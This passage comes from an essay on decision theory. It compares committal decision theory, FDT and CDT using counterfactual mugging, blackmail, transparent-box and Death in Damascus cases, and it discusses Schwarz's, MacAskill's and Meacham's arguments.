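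David Gauthier and some other philosophers have proposed theories on which a rational agent carries out a plan that it had good reason to adopt. The agent in counterfactual mugging adopted no plan, because it learned of the game only after the coin had landed. Meacham's "committal decision theory" is meant to cover such agents. It tells them to do what they would have bound themselves to do if they had been able to. The value of a strategy S is

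Σ ic(w : S) × iu(w),

where the sum runs over all the ways w that the world might be. In the evidential version, ic(w : S) is the probability that the agent initially gave to w on the assumption that it follows S, and iu(w) is the value it initially gave to w. Paying on heads has the same value as before, $4,950 against $0 for refusing, so the agent pays, even though it never made a promise.

A natural objection is that an agent should act on what it believes now, not on what it used to believe. Meacham answers that his theory uses what the agent has learned, because a strategy can prescribe different acts for different beliefs. In counterfactual mugging, the strategy requires payment only once the agent has learned that the coin landed heads. Meacham adds that if "reasonable" means maximising expected utility by one's current beliefs, the objection is circular. This is a good defence, but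 it doesn't give someone who has seen heads a reason to pay. Meacham justifies his theory by how well its recommendations fit our intuitions, and admits that some of them are counterintuitive. The evidential version, for example, recommends taking one transparent box even when it is visibly empty.

Schwarz's main objection to FDT concerns its recommendations in cases like blackmail. Suppose a blackmailer threatens to reveal a secret that would ruin you, and asks for $1 to keep quiet. The blackmailer is extremely good, though not perfect, at predicting who will pay, and you are certain that nothing similar will happen to you again. According to FDT, you should refuse, because people who would refuse seldom get blackmailed. Schwarz calls this "insane" because you are already being blackmailed, so avoiding it isn't one of your options. He concedes that neither side can prove its judgement from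 premises that the other accepts.

Whether refusing is the optimal policy depends on how bad ruin is and how often the blackmailer is wrong. Suppose that ruin is equivalent to losing $1,000,000, and that the blackmailer's prediction is wrong with probability e. Someone who would refuse receives a threat with probability e, so a policy of refusing costs $1,000,000e on average. Someone who would pay receives a threat with probability 1 − e, so a policy of paying costs 1 − e dollars on average. Refusing is therefore optimal only if e is less than one in 1,000,001. If the blackmailer makes more mistakes than that, the optimal policy is to pay, as Schwarz recommends.

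The conflict remains when the predictor is accurate enough. In one transparent-box problem, the predictor fills a box if it expects the agent to take only that box on seeing it empty. Suppose the predictor errs once in a million times, and the sum in the other box is raised to $500,000. A policy of taking one box when it is empty and both when it is full averages about $1,499,998, while always taking both averages about $500,001. But one time in a million, an agent with the better policy finds the box empty and leaves behind $500,000 that it can see and could take.

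Critics think such cases show that FDT is wrong about what to do. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, Will MacAskill notes that many people in the rationalist community take FDT very seriously, but academic decision theorists don't. According to *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, he considers it a decisive objection that FDT sometimes tells an agent to accept a loss so that other versions of itself will do better, even when the agent has no reason to think those versions exist.

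Defenders reply that critics look only at cases where the policy does badly. One commenter on *A Reaction to Wolfgang Schwarz's On Functional Decision Theory* complains that rival theories do better only "in zero-probability worlds". But the bad cases can happen, since Schwarz stipulates a fallible blackmailer, and an agent in the example above does sometimes see an empty box. A better reply is that the agent can't make an exception for the rare case and keep the benefits of the policy. If it would take the $500,000 on seeing an empty box, the predictor will nearly always leave the box empty. Critics can accept this and answer that an agent already looking at an empty box can no longer get those benefits.

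Schwarz also suggests getting some of the benefits that FDT promises by changing what the agent cares about. Consider two clones who must each stay silent or confess. Both get one year in prison if they stay silent and five if they confess. If only one confesses, that clone goes free and the other gets ten years. A selfish CDT agent confesses. A CDT agent that cares equally about both clones' sentences looks at the total, which is two years if both stay silent and ten otherwise, so staying silent is never worse and sometimes better. Similarly, a CDT agent with enough pride would rather suffer ruin than give in to a blackmailer, so blackmailers would have little reason to target it. Changing what the agent cares about changes the loss function, so these examples don't show that CDT reaches the optimum for a selfish agent. Schwarz accepts that his agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's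 problem, but says that such situations practically never arise.

### The moment of evaluation and the policies on the list

The policy an agent would have wanted to commit to earlier can depend on the moment considered and on how one evaluates the commitment, so it may not be the optimal policy. For example, CDT recommends two-boxing against the DNA-reading predictor of Cooper and colleagues when the choice is evaluated at any time after the agent's birth. Meacham describes a similar predictor that forecasts the choice before the agent is born. Against it, even a CDT agent that can bind itself takes both boxes and gets $1,000.

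The appeal to commitment is therefore stronger in some problems than in others. In counterfactual mugging, a causalist who considers the game before the toss and the prediction agrees that a binding promise to pay would be worthwhile. The remaining question is whether an agent that made no promise should act as if it had. With the DNA predictor, a causalist sees no benefit in the promise itself. One-boxing is optimal only if we let the forecast vary with the policy even though the policy doesn't cause the forecast. Causalists reject this same move in the original problem.

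The optimal loss also depends on which policies are available. In Death in Damascus, it is 1 if the man has to choose a city outright and 1/2 if he can toss a coin whose outcome Death can't foresee. Meacham regards these as two different problems, because the coin gives the man extra options. We can't fairly criticise a theory for failing to achieve a loss of 1/2 when the man has no coin.

It can be harder to tell whether a policy is available when it involves a later choice. Meacham describes an alcoholic who likes the atmosphere of her local bar but expects that she would start drinking if she went. The best strategy is to go and not drink, and committal decision theory tells her to go. EDT tells her to stay at home, because it accounts for what she will probably do at the bar. If we include "go and don't drink" among her policies, its expected loss is the optimal loss, but she shouldn't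 expect to achieve that loss.

Wells uses the philosopher John Pollock's strict test of what counts as an option. Something is an option for an agent only if the agent is certain to do it if it tries. By this test, looking at the light and then taking the box for free isn't an option for an EDT agent, because the agent expects to change its mind after looking. The definition of a Newcombian problem has no such test, so a policy can count as available even if the agent would no longer want to follow it when the time came.

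This matters less to a designer who can make an agent follow any policy they choose. Barnett distinguishes the question of which decision theory to program into an AI from that of which theory best describes ideal rationality. A designer may ignore problems the system will never face, but a theory of ideal rationality has to give the right answer in those too. If a designer expects predictors to respond to the system's policy, a theory's failure to achieve the optimal loss is a clear reason to reject it. But someone who has just seen the coin land heads can agree with the designer and still ask why they should hand over the $100.
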